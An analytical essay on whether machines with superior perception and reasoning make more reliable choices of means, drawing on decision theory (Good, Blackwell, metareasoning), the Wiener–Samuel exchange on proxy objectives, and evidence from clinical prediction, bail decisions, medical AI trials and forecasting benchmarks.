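# Does reasoning beyond human ability make a machine's judgements about means more reliable than ours?

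## What is an instrumental judgement, and what would make it reliable?

An instrumental judgement, or judgement about means, is a judgement that one action will serve a given end better than the alternatives. A traveller with a flight to catch makes one when she decides to drive to the airport by the motorway instead of the back roads. Doctors, engineers and generals make them in their work, and so do machines, such as route-finding programs and AI systems that write software with little supervision. If a machine perceived and reasoned better than any person, would its judgements about means be more reliable than ours, and reliable for whom? If they would be more reliable, people would have a reason to defer to them even where they cannot follow the machine's reasoning.

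Aristotle wrote that "we deliberate not about ends, but about means," a line that Stuart Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) puts at the root of modern artificial intelligence. The same goal can be an end in one decision and a means in another. For a traveller comparing roads to the airport, catching her flight is the end, but it is also a means of getting to a wedding. If the couple call the wedding off, she no longer cares which road is best. An end is whatever the person choosing holds fixed while comparing means. Even a perfect answer about roads doesn't settle whether the wedding is worth a flight.

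### The four parts of a judgement

Some invented numbers help. Bag drop closes in 60 minutes. The motorway takes 30 minutes on nine mornings in ten and 90 minutes on the tenth, when it jams. The back roads always take 40. To choose between them, a person or a program has to perceive the present situation, predict what each action would cause, search for actions worth comparing, and score the outcomes by some objective. The standard rule for combining the four is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

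best action = argmax over a in A of Σₛ P(s | e, a) × U(s)

For each action a, the rule multiplies the probability of every outcome s by that outcome's value and adds up the products. "Argmax" picks the action with the largest total.

| Part | Symbol it supplies | In the traveller's case |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | e, the evidence about the present situation | the time, the weather, an accident report |
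| Predicting | P, the probability of each outcome given the evidence and the action | a 10% chance of a jam on the motorway |
| Searching | A, the set of actions under consideration, and the argmax over it | motorway, back roads, perhaps a train |
| Scoring | U, the utility function, which gives each outcome a number | minutes on the road, or whether she catches the flight |

Each part can fail separately. A program with no access to accident reports works from a poor e. If it never lists the train, comparing the two roads more carefully won't add the train to its options. P needs particular attention because it must be the probability that an action would bring about an outcome, which is not always the frequency with which the two occur together. Suppose local drivers take the back roads mainly when they are already late. Records will then show more missed flights among people who took the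 back roads, and a program that treats that frequency as P will recommend the motorway for a bad reason.

No real system compares every possible action. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) sketches the same structure as a program for the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*. The program has a function that scores outcomes, a predictor that estimates the score each action would bring, and a search that returns an action with a relatively high estimate. He calls the search "sorta-argmax" because there may not be time to evaluate everything. Writing the scoring function is a separate job from accurate prediction and clever search, which he considers basically the whole problem of AI.

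Prediction is easily confused with scoring, and backgammon illustrates the difference. Russell points out in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that a designer can state the game's objective in a sentence: every position before the end scores zero, and the final position scores between −192 and +192, depending on how the game finished and on the doubling cube. The utility of a mid-game position is far more complicated, because it is an expectation over all the dice rolls still to come. A program with exactly the right objective may therefore still misjudge a position badly. More computing or practice can correct this failure of prediction, but the same sort of practice would not correct a wrong objective.

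The four parts describe what a judgement depends on, and a machine need not have a separate component for each. Russell notes that some learning systems estimate the value of each state, while others learn a direct rule from situation to action in which nothing corresponds neatly to P or to U. A system can also be much stronger in one part than in another. In Russell's example, a search engine has a very good memory but cannot plan at all, and a chess program is the reverse. "Reasons better than people" may therefore be true of one part of a system's judgement and false of another.

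Capability, as AI researchers use the term, is the combination of perceiving, predicting and searching. Better perception raises expected utility, and decision theorists call the size of that increase the value of information. Alignment is the degree to which a system's objective matches what its principal wants. The principal is the person or group the system acts for. Researchers disagree about whether enough capability would by itself correct a bad objective. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which implies that greater capability need not correct a bad objective.

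### Reliable by whose score?

Reliability here depends on how often, and by how much, judgements fall short of the best available choice, measured against a stated objective. The choice of objective affects which option counts as best. Suppose the traveller's route program scores outcomes only by minutes on the road. The motorway averages 36 minutes (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 90) and the back roads 40, so the program recommends the motorway, which is the right choice by that score.

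The traveller cares about minutes too, but she counts missing her flight as equal to losing 500 of them. Her score for the motorway is therefore 36 minutes plus a 10% chance of losing 500, which comes to 86. Her score for the back roads is 40. The program recommended a route that is more than twice as bad by her score, even though it had flawless information about the traffic, correct probabilities and a complete list of roads. Its objective was a proxy, a stand-in that only partly matches what the principal wants. On most trips she has no flight to catch and the two scores are the same, so she has no occasion to notice that they can differ.

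The principal's own U is something of an idealisation. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. One axiom, transitivity, requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Actual people break these axioms. So a claim that a machine's judgement is reliable "for us" depends on a decision about which of our inconsistent preferences to count, and is only as definite as that decision.

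### Average accuracy, calibration and the worst errors

Even with the objective settled, "more reliable" can mean at least three things. The most familiar is average accuracy, which can be measured as the share of cases in which the system picks the best option, or as the average amount by which it falls short. These two measures can disagree. On nine mornings in ten, the motorway turns out to be faster and the traveller would have caught her flight that way. In hindsight, then, the motorway is the better choice nine times as often as the back roads, but her average loss is 46 minutes smaller on the back roads, because counting the best picks leaves out the size of the losses. No single morning can show whether she chose well, since a good choice sometimes turns out badly.

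Calibration concerns the probabilities that go into the judgement. A forecaster is well calibrated if, among all the events to which she gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If jams happen on 10% of mornings, a program that gives a 10% chance of a jam every morning is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone tell a bad morning from a good one. Poor calibration, however, can ruin an otherwise sound decision. Suppose the route program has the traveller's own objective but puts the chance of a jam at 1% when it is really 10%. It then calculates 35.6 minutes for the motorway against 40 for the back roads, and wrongly recommends the motorway. With this objective, the back roads are better once the chance of a jam exceeds a break-even point of just under 1.8%. If the objective were driving time alone, the break-even point would be nearly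 17%, and the motorway would be the right choice at either 1% or 10%. How much calibration matters therefore depends, again, on how U values the outcomes.

Reliability also depends on how bad the rare worst errors are. Suppose one route program wastes two minutes on each of a thousand trips, while another is perfect on 999 and on the other sends the car down a flooded road, losing 2,000 minutes. Both lose two minutes per trip on average. In principle, a utility function that weighted every disaster correctly would account for this, since the expected value would already include the flood. In practice, tests rarely catch such errors. A failure that occurs independently once in 10,000 cases will be absent from a test of 1,000 cases about nine times in ten. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than that, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A good average record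 can therefore coexist with rare errors of almost any size, including irreversible ones.

### Wiener, Samuel and Russell

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) is the classic statement of the worry that a machine could be excellent at means and wrong about ends. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, began with programs that learned to beat their own programmers at checkers after ten to twenty hours of play. He concluded that machines can exceed some of their designers' limits, and that they work so fast that people may criticise their actions long after it could do any good. If people cannot efficiently interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, they need to be certain that the goal they have given it is "the purpose which we really desire", not a showy copy of it.

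His examples are of proxy objectives. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine cannot learn to direct a nuclear war from real ones, because enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity, so its designers must use a war game as a proxy. If the game's rules of victory differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may "win a nominal victory on points" and lose everything else, including national survival.

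Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose checkers program had done much to start the discussion, replied in September 1960, also in *Science*. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, he contradicted Wiener by name. In the excerpt in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes, "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic." He argues that a machine has no will and that, barring malfunction, only what someone put into it comes out. Any intentions it seems to have are, in his view, the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down.

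Samuel and Wiener did not disagree about the facts. Samuel had reported that a program could learn to outplay its author within eight or ten hours of machine time, given the rules, an incomplete list of features that might matter, and what he called "a sense of direction". In the formula's terms, the program learned how much each feature of a position should count, and Samuel supplied the objective. So he was right that the purpose came from him, but this does not answer Wiener's warning, which was about purposes that people put in. The bottle factory could ruin its owner without having a will of its own, if its target were badly chosen and nobody were watching. Samuel's point about subsidiary intentions is better, since a programmer who wrote all the rules might hope to foresee where they lead. Wiener's evidence was that the programmer of a learning program often could not.

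Two decades later, Samuel (1981), in his comments on *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, judged that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified" and that computers had done a great deal of good. That seems fair for computers up to 1981, but it has little bearing on the case Wiener had singled out, a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to step in.

Russell later argued that the problem lies in the field's definition of intelligence. The idea of rational action passed from Aristotle to the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld, who proposed maximising the expected value of the outcome, and to Daniel Bernoulli, who replaced money with utility. AI researchers adopted this idea and defined a machine as intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Russell calls this the standard model, in which "we define the objectives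 and the machine does the rest". Route planners with cost functions and programs that learn from rewards both fit the model. Economics, statistics and control theory also follow it.

On this definition, high-quality decisions need not produce good outcomes for people. Russell drew this conclusion in a 2014 comment, which Soares reprints, in the discussion that followed Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Russell wrote that the concern is simply the ability to make high-quality decisions, where quality "refers to the expected outcome utility of actions taken" and the utility function is "presumably, specified by the human designer". The machine's judgement is therefore measured against a standard that people have written, and a mistake in that standard will not show up as a loss of quality.

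In an essay for Edge, Russell wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". He also rejected the engineers' defence that the system's decisions are fine and it is hardly to blame for having the wrong utility function, because nobody would accept that excuse from a person. We expect people to learn both how the world works and what is worth wanting in it, and we blame them if they learn only the first.

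## Why would better perception and reasoning give better decisions?

A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient may see her for only ten minutes. He half remembers a relevant paper, weighs the two or three treatments he knows well, and does all this worse at the end of a night shift than at the start. A machine with more sensors, a complete memory and a faster search would be less limited in each of these ways. That is a reason to prefer its judgement about how to reach a goal it shares with the doctor.

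1. The best means to a given end is the action with the highest expected utility, given the evidence within reach.
2. A chooser comes closer to that action by perceiving and remembering more of the evidence, by predicting more accurately what each action would cause, and by comparing more actions.
3. People perceive little of the evidence, forget part of it, tire, and compare few actions.
4. A machine that perceives and reasons better than people has less of each failing, and no new failing that outweighs the gain.
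5. Its choices of means will therefore be better than ours on average.

The fourth premise describes a hypothetical machine, and only the record of real machines can show whether any of them fits the description. The second premise needs more support than common sense, because people sometimes choose worse after reading more or thinking longer. That support comes from decision theory, where several theorems show that an ideal agent can't expect to do worse by having more information.

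### Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers machines that greatly outperform people in virtually every intellectual field. He argues that such a machine would have a better vantage point than ours, and that its beliefs would "probably, on most topics" be more likely than ours to be true. He concludes that we should defer to its opinion "whenever feasible", and calls this the principle of epistemic deference.

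Bostrom largely assumes that we should defer to a superintelligence about means. In his view, the obvious reason to build one is to hand over the work of finding effective ways to realise a given value. He uses this principle as a starting point for proposing that we also hand over some of the work of choosing the value.

The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, a short entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, paraphrases the principle without his qualification "probably, on most topics", as if the machine were superior on every question. The qualification matters because a machine could be right more often than people on most topics and still be worse on the one at hand. People also cannot defer to an opinion they cannot obtain in time, which his phrase "whenever feasible" allows for.

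The principle also concerns beliefs, not choices of action. A machine with more accurate beliefs than the doctor's helps the patient only if it applies them to the patient's objective and gives her the opinion its reasoning supports.

### Good's theorem on free information

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Suppose one estimate of a horse's chances uses only the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, and another uses everything the bettor knows about the race. On the theory of probability that Ayer was attacking, each estimate is correct relative to its own evidence, so it is hard to say what is wrong with betting on the first. The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a proof that a rational agent who can observe something free of charge before choosing should expect to do at least as well as if she chose at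 once. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) goes through the proof.

Suppose a patient has a disease with probability 0.3. Left untreated, the disease causes 10 units of harm. A treatment always cures it but causes 4 units of harm, whether or not the patient is ill. Leaving her untreated causes 0.3 × 10 = 3 units on average, so without further information the best choice is not to treat. Now give the doctor a harmless test that is always right. He treats only the 30% of patients who test positive, and the expected harm per patient falls to 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The test cures no one itself, but it reduces expected harm by 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 because it shows the doctor which patients to treat.

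In the general proof, A₁, A₂, … are the possible actions and E₁, E₂, … are the possible results of the observation. EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) is the expected utility of Aⱼ once the agent knows that the result is Eₖ.

1. An agent who chooses without looking must take the same action whatever the result would have been. The most she can expect is the best average: maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ).
2. An agent who looks first can take a different action after each result. She can expect the average of the bests: Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ).
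3. The agent who looks could always ignore the result and take the action she would have taken blind. That would give her exactly the expected utility in step 1.
4. After each result, the action she actually picks is at least as good as the blind one. Averaged over all the results, then, she does at least as well.

The two sums are equal only when the same action is best after every result, so the observation could not have improved the decision. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note unpublished at his death in 1930, had already proved that free knowledge improves decisions in expectation.

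Good applied the result to memory as well. He treated looking up evidence an agent already has as one more observation, which is worth making as long as it takes practically no time or effort. That condition is nearly met for everything a machine has stored in a searchable memory, but not for everything a tired doctor knows. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved the same result for an agent whose evidence shifts her probabilities without making anything certain, as a blurred scan might.

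The proof also makes the argument for deference exact. Suppose a machine sees the test result and decides for the patient, who never sees it. If the machine has her utilities and probabilities, then after each result it will choose what she would have chosen. So by her own reckoning, handing over the decision is worth the same 1.8 as reading the test herself, even if she can't check the machine's choice.

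### When is one sensor better than another?

Good's theorem compares some information with none. Claiming that a machine perceives better than a person requires comparing two sources of information, and the mathematician David Blackwell worked out when one source is at least as good as another for every decision. He wrote about experiments, meaning anything whose result depends, partly by chance, on the true state of the world, such as a blood test or a camera. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, adopted a demanding definition from three earlier authors. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person using the first can achieve any pattern of expected losses achievable with the second.

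Nobody could check this condition for every decision problem, but Blackwell proved that it holds whenever someone could use only the first reading and some dice to produce a reading that is related to the truth in exactly the same way as the second. The second sensor is then equivalent to the first with noise added, which economists call a garbling. In 1951 he could prove the converse only for two possible states of the world, such as ill and healthy. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) gave a new proof that the two ways of comparing experiments are equivalent, and no longer required the experiments to have finitely many results.

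Many pairs of sensors are not related in this way, including some pairs of imperfect tests for the disease. Suppose a sensitive test is positive for every ill patient, but also for half of the healthy ones. A specific test is never positive for a healthy patient, but detects only half of the ill ones. Either could be a garbled version of the perfect test, but neither is a garbled version of the other. Which one the doctor should want depends on the price of the treatment.

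| What the doctor has | Expected cost when treatment costs 4 | Expected cost when treatment costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 3 | 1 |
| Sensitive test | 2.6 | 0.65 |
| Specific test | 2.1 | 1 |
| Perfect test | 1.2 | 0.3 |

When treatment costs 4, the specific test is the better of the two imperfect ones. When treatment costs 1, the specific test is worthless, even though it gives the right answer for 85% of patients and the sensitive test for only 65%. A patient who tests negative on the specific test still has about an 18% chance of being ill, so leaving her untreated costs about 1.8 on average. The doctor therefore treats her anyway, as he would have done with no test.

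This makes "perceives better than people" a stronger claim than it sounds. A machine that receives everything the doctor perceives, and more, has the better sensor for every decision, because it can ignore the rest. A machine that reads every scan and lab report but never sees the patient wince when she sits down may be far better informed for most decisions but worse informed for a few, and no general theorem ranks it above the doctor. Combining the machine's information with the doctor's helps. Blackwell showed that if one sensor is sufficient for another, in his sense, and a third is independent of both, adding the third to each preserves the ranking. So an improved camera is still an improvement in a car that also has an independent radar.

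### Thinking as a kind of observation

The argument so far doesn't explain why better reasoning should help. The ideal agent in Good's proof already knows everything that follows from her evidence, so she could learn nothing new by thinking. Real reasoners have to work out what follows from their evidence. A chess program, for example, has the whole position in memory but still has to search for a good move.

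Computer scientists deal with this by treating a computation as an observation that uses up resources. *Selecting Computations* (2012) models each computation as a random variable, and running the computation reveals the variable's value. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) traces the idea to Ronald Howard, who first quantified the economic gain from a piece of information, and to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who extended this to an agent's own calculations and called the theory rational metareasoning. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from running it and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and act.

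In theory, more thinking is worthwhile only up to a point. *Selecting Computations* (2014) proves that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. In the medical example, perfect information is worth 1.8, so if a program can learn about the disease only by running simulations that cost 0.05 each, the best policy runs at most 36 of them on average. The cost has to include the cost of delay, which rises very quickly when a program is deciding whether a car should brake.

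The value of a computation is difficult to work out because a computation that is useless alone may be useful in combination with others. Suppose each simulation gives the right answer 60% of the time, independently of the others. One positive result raises the probability of disease from 30% to about 39%. Treatment at a cost of 4 makes sense only above 40%, so a single simulation cannot change the decision and has no value if the program will stop after it. Two positive results raise the probability to about 49%, which does change the decision, and the two simulations together are worth 0.2. A program that looked only one step ahead would stop too early. *Selecting Computations* proves that whenever such a short-sighted policy would go on computing, the best policy would too, but the example shows that the converse is false.

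The value of thinking also differs from the amount of uncertainty it removes. According to *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026), the two coincide when the agent's loss is logarithmic, which means scoring a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, but they do not coincide in general. Of the two imperfect tests, the specific one removes about 0.31 bits (the standard unit of information) of uncertainty about the disease and the sensitive one about 0.23, but when treatment costs 1 only the sensitive test is worth having. A machine built to become certain as fast as possible could spend its effort on questions that make no difference to what it should do.

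Still, the theory supports the second premise. A faster machine could copy a slower machine's calculations step by step, stop where the slower one stops, and finish sooner, so it should expect to do at least as well. The premise also has some practical support. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* reports that two research teams altered Monte Carlo tree search, a method that evaluates moves by simulating what might follow them, so that it chose its first step by value of information. Both found significant improvements from this simple change.

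### What the theorems assume

Good's theorem compares an agent with her less informed self, using her own utilities and probabilities to evaluate both. It doesn't compare a machine with a person, so we need several further assumptions about the machine to conclude that its choices are better for us.

Better information reliably improves a machine's decisions for us only if the machine uses our utilities. If it has a proxy objective, like the route program's, free information will still raise its expected score, but a sharper sensor can lead it to harm the people it acts for.

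It also needs probabilities that fit the world. Torsell describes two arguments by the Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson, who anticipated much of Good's reasoning in 1931. In the first, a better-informed gambler really does win at least as much as a less informed one, provided her probabilities equal the actual frequencies of the events she bets on. Without that assumption, the second argument shows only that her expected winnings are at least as large by her own probabilities. Good's theorem has the same limit. Suppose a program believes that the test for the disease is perfect, but the test actually comes out positive for half of all patients, ill or not. The program calculates that using the test will bring the expected cost down to 1.2. It will actually treat half the patients, at an average cost of 2, and leave another 15% ill and untreated, at an average cost of 1.5. The total is 3.5,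 whereas ignoring the test would have cost 3. A program that learned a test's error rate in one hospital could make a milder version of this mistake in another.

A defender of the argument can reply that good reasoning includes having good probabilities. A superior reasoner would notice that half the patients were testing positive when it expected 30%, and would revise its opinion of the test. The reply is fair, but it adds a factual claim about the machine that does not follow from Good's theorem.

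Revision also depends on having the right explanation available. Good assumes that his list of hypotheses covers every possibility. Suppose that a program allows for only two explanations of a positive result, the disease and a random error that occurs one time in ten, but a harmless infection also triggers the test every time. A healthy patient with the infection tests positive three times in a row. The program reasons correctly from its model, yet its probability of disease climbs from 30% to 99.7%, and further tests will raise it more. People have incomplete models too, but a doctor who has heard that the infection is going round may know the explanation that the program's model leaves out.

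The agent must then use what she learns correctly. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021), points out that the proof assumes she will update her probabilities by the standard rule and then choose the action with the highest expected utility. Real machines only approximate both steps, so comparing more actions can make their choices worse. A longer list can't hurt if the estimates are exact, because the old best action is still on it, but if they are inexact, each added action might be overrated and chosen over a better one. If a program considers 50 useless remedies, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking better than the right choice, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of them will.

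Finally, the information has to be free. If getting it takes money, time or a patient's discomfort, the agent can simply subtract that from the information's value. Schwarz discusses harder cases, in which looking changes what the options are worth or is evidence about what they contain. A reader who learns who the villain is will no longer enjoy the crime novel, so she may reasonably prefer to choose her book without knowing. In a stranger case, a reliable predictor has already filled two boxes. If she foresaw that the agent would look out of the window to check for rain, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white. If she foresaw that he wouldn't, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black. He thinks the two equally likely. Without looking, he would take the white box, which holds $1 on average. If he looks, he will be confident that she foresaw it and will take the black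 box, which by his present probabilities holds only 50 cents on average. Schwarz's reasoning here uses causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about.

Schwarz concludes that Good's theorem is false as a general claim. His counterexamples are unusual, and a routine blood test rarely resembles them, but they may be more common for machines that other parties study closely. For example, if rivals set their prices by predicting what a bidding program will look up, the program could do better by not looking up that information.

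## Where do machines already judge better than people?

The fourth premise of the argument for deference, that a machine reasons better than people, needs evidence from real machines. Psychologists began collecting such evidence in the first half of the twentieth century, when the "machines" were formulas that a clerk could work out by hand.

### Formulas against clinicians

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what will happen to a person. A clinician reads the person's file, perhaps interviews them, and forms an opinion, while a statistician puts a few facts about them into a formula fitted to past cases. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both methods, on outcomes such as success in training or recovery from mental illness. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or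 better.

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, repeated the comparison with 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate in 63 studies and clearly less accurate in 8, with no clear difference in the other 65. Experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones. Clinicians also did relatively worse when they had interviews, whereas Good's ideal agent never expects to do worse by learning more.

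Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. The formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, as he nearly always does, but the person knows that he has just broken his leg, and the formula has no variable for that. In practice it is hard to tell such a decisive fact from a hunch, and the clinicians' record suggests that they were not very good at it.

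### The bail study

A judge deciding on bail chooses between two means, releasing a defendant until trial or holding him in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied about 750,000 such decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a program on part of the records to estimate the chance that a defendant, if released, would fail to appear in court. Judges released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those released failed to appear. They released nearly half of the 1% whom the program rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

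The records couldn't show what the jailed defendants would have done if free. To get round this, the researchers used the fact that cases reach judges more or less by chance and that some judges are more lenient than others. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, all of whom had known outcomes, and let the program jail the riskiest until its jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. The program had fewer failures than the stricter judges at the same rate. In a simulated citywide policy, which needed further assumptions about the jailed, it could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. ("Crime" here includes failing to appear.)

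"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" warns that these gains might be partly an illusion, because of what it calls omitted-payoff bias. The program was scored on one outcome, while a judge may care about several. If she releases a risky defendant because he is the only carer of two children, the program's score counts that as a mistake, even though it serves her own objective. The paper tested the other objectives that could be measured, and found that the program could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. It could not test objectives for which it had no data, such as keeping a carer with his children.

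Later work has partly addressed the warning. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), Ashesh Rambachan found that for at least 20% of the New York judges, no plausible set of preferences could explain their choices if their beliefs about risk were accurate. This result depends on his assumptions about which features of a defendant bear on risk but not on the judge's preferences. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better.

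However, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, report that showing judges a risk score in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, did not make their decisions more accurate, and that following the score alone would have made them worse. The score was a simple points system, much cruder than the New York program. A finding that one algorithm outperforms judges evidently does not apply to every other algorithm.

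### Patients and start-ups

Some medical studies compare machines with doctors without telling the graders whose work they are grading. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), trained actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted either a primary care doctor or AMIE, a Google system built for medical conversation, by text chat, without knowing which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', and specialist doctors rated it higher on 30 of 32 aspects of the consultation. Text chat gave AMIE an advantage, since doctors rarely work that way and could not examine anybody.

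*GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to judgements about means, because doctors had to decide what to do next for a patient. The trial randomly assigned 92 doctors to use either GPT-4 plus the usual reference works or the reference works alone. The doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher, and GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors using it. Both trials used models that are now several generations old, so their results probably understate what a current system could do. However, both scored answers against experts' opinions of good care, and neither tracked whether real patients got better.

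*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared how well language models, 346 managers and three trained investors predicted how 30 American technology ventures would rank by money raised on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. The ventures were still raising money, so no model could have seen the results in training. The correlation between predicted and actual rank ranged from 0.04 to 0.45 for the human evaluators. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74, which meant ordering nearly four in five pairs of ventures correctly. Adding human judgement to its forecasts made them less accurate. With only 30 ventures, the 95% confidence interval for the model's correlation runs from roughly 0.5 to almost 0.9, so the size of its lead is quite uncertain.

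### Have machines caught up with the best forecasters?

Forecasting tournaments cover a much wider range of subjects, and they compare machines with people who have proven records. A superforecaster is someone who has repeatedly been among the most accurate in such tournaments. The usual measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% for an event that occurs scores 0.09, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

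In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put superforecasters ahead of AI models and projected parity for late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters, has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from templates applied to series such as share prices and economic statistics. Market questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or publish forecasts of them.

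On dataset questions, AI systems had matched the superforecasters in May, and 17 submissions ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard by July. These questions suit a machine because answering them is largely a matter of looking up data and working out how often things happen. The institute considered market questions a better test of human-like skill because many concern novel, one-off events. On market questions, a system from the company Cassi AI was the first from a named developer to rank above the superforecasters' median. It splits a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines several models' forecasts.

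The claim of parity rests on tests of the hypothesis that a system and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that, if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Failing to detect a difference in this way does not establish that the two are equally accurate. The institute called the results more consistent with parity than with outperformance. It also noted that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

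Good Judgment's reply, *Not So Fast*, pressed this last point. The superforecasters had worked largely alone in July 2024 and barely updated their answers, although teamwork and updating are central to how they normally forecast. Good Judgment also objected that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from a database alone. The company sells superforecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute had itself acknowledged the baseline's age. The institute has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 and does not appear to have published one yet.

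Another objection is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price with each market question. A price on a prediction market is roughly the traders' joint estimate of the probability, so a system that merely copied it would look like a good forecaster without adding any information. Good Judgment pointed out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

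*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This comparison slightly overstates the failure, because Dominus used the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was about ten days fresher than the price in the prompts. Copying the older price would score about 70.9 on ForecastBench's published index, where higher is better, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher.

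| Forecaster on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, given the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price supplied | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, July 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Always answering 50% would score 50, so the baseline models added very little information to the market price, and their adjustments made it slightly less accurate. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, came closest to a proven advantage over the market. Each would pass an ordinary significance test if tested alone. ForecastBench's results on these questions therefore support a claim about only a few elaborate systems, which start from what human traders already believe.

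Live competitions avoid the problem of an old baseline. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, AI systems came first, second and fifth on 5 September 2026, and humans came third and fourth. According to the Hindustan Times, it was the first time an AI had won. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot alone and estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Hundreds of entrants forecast things like the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and no question ran for more than about four months.

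Metaculus also pays ten forecasters with excellent records, its Pros, to compete against bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a margin that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros' lead was 20 points. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot.

The best machines now forecast about as well as the best people over a few months, and for far less money. A superforecast can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. None of these contests shows that the machines are reliably better. Betting against the market would be a harder test, and it has produced some gains. FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a portfolio of $100,000, and one of the developers behind another company,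 Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million. But the Preseen developer's return was the sixth-best in the history of the betting site Kalshi, and a list of the best returns would also include the luckiest gamblers.

### Forecasting an event and choosing an action

The forecaster who writes the newsletter Telling the Future, and works with Preseen, doubts that accuracy is still the main difficulty. A decision-maker often doesn't know what to do with the probability of one outcome. She needs to know what would make the outcome more or less likely, and she has many possible actions to compare.

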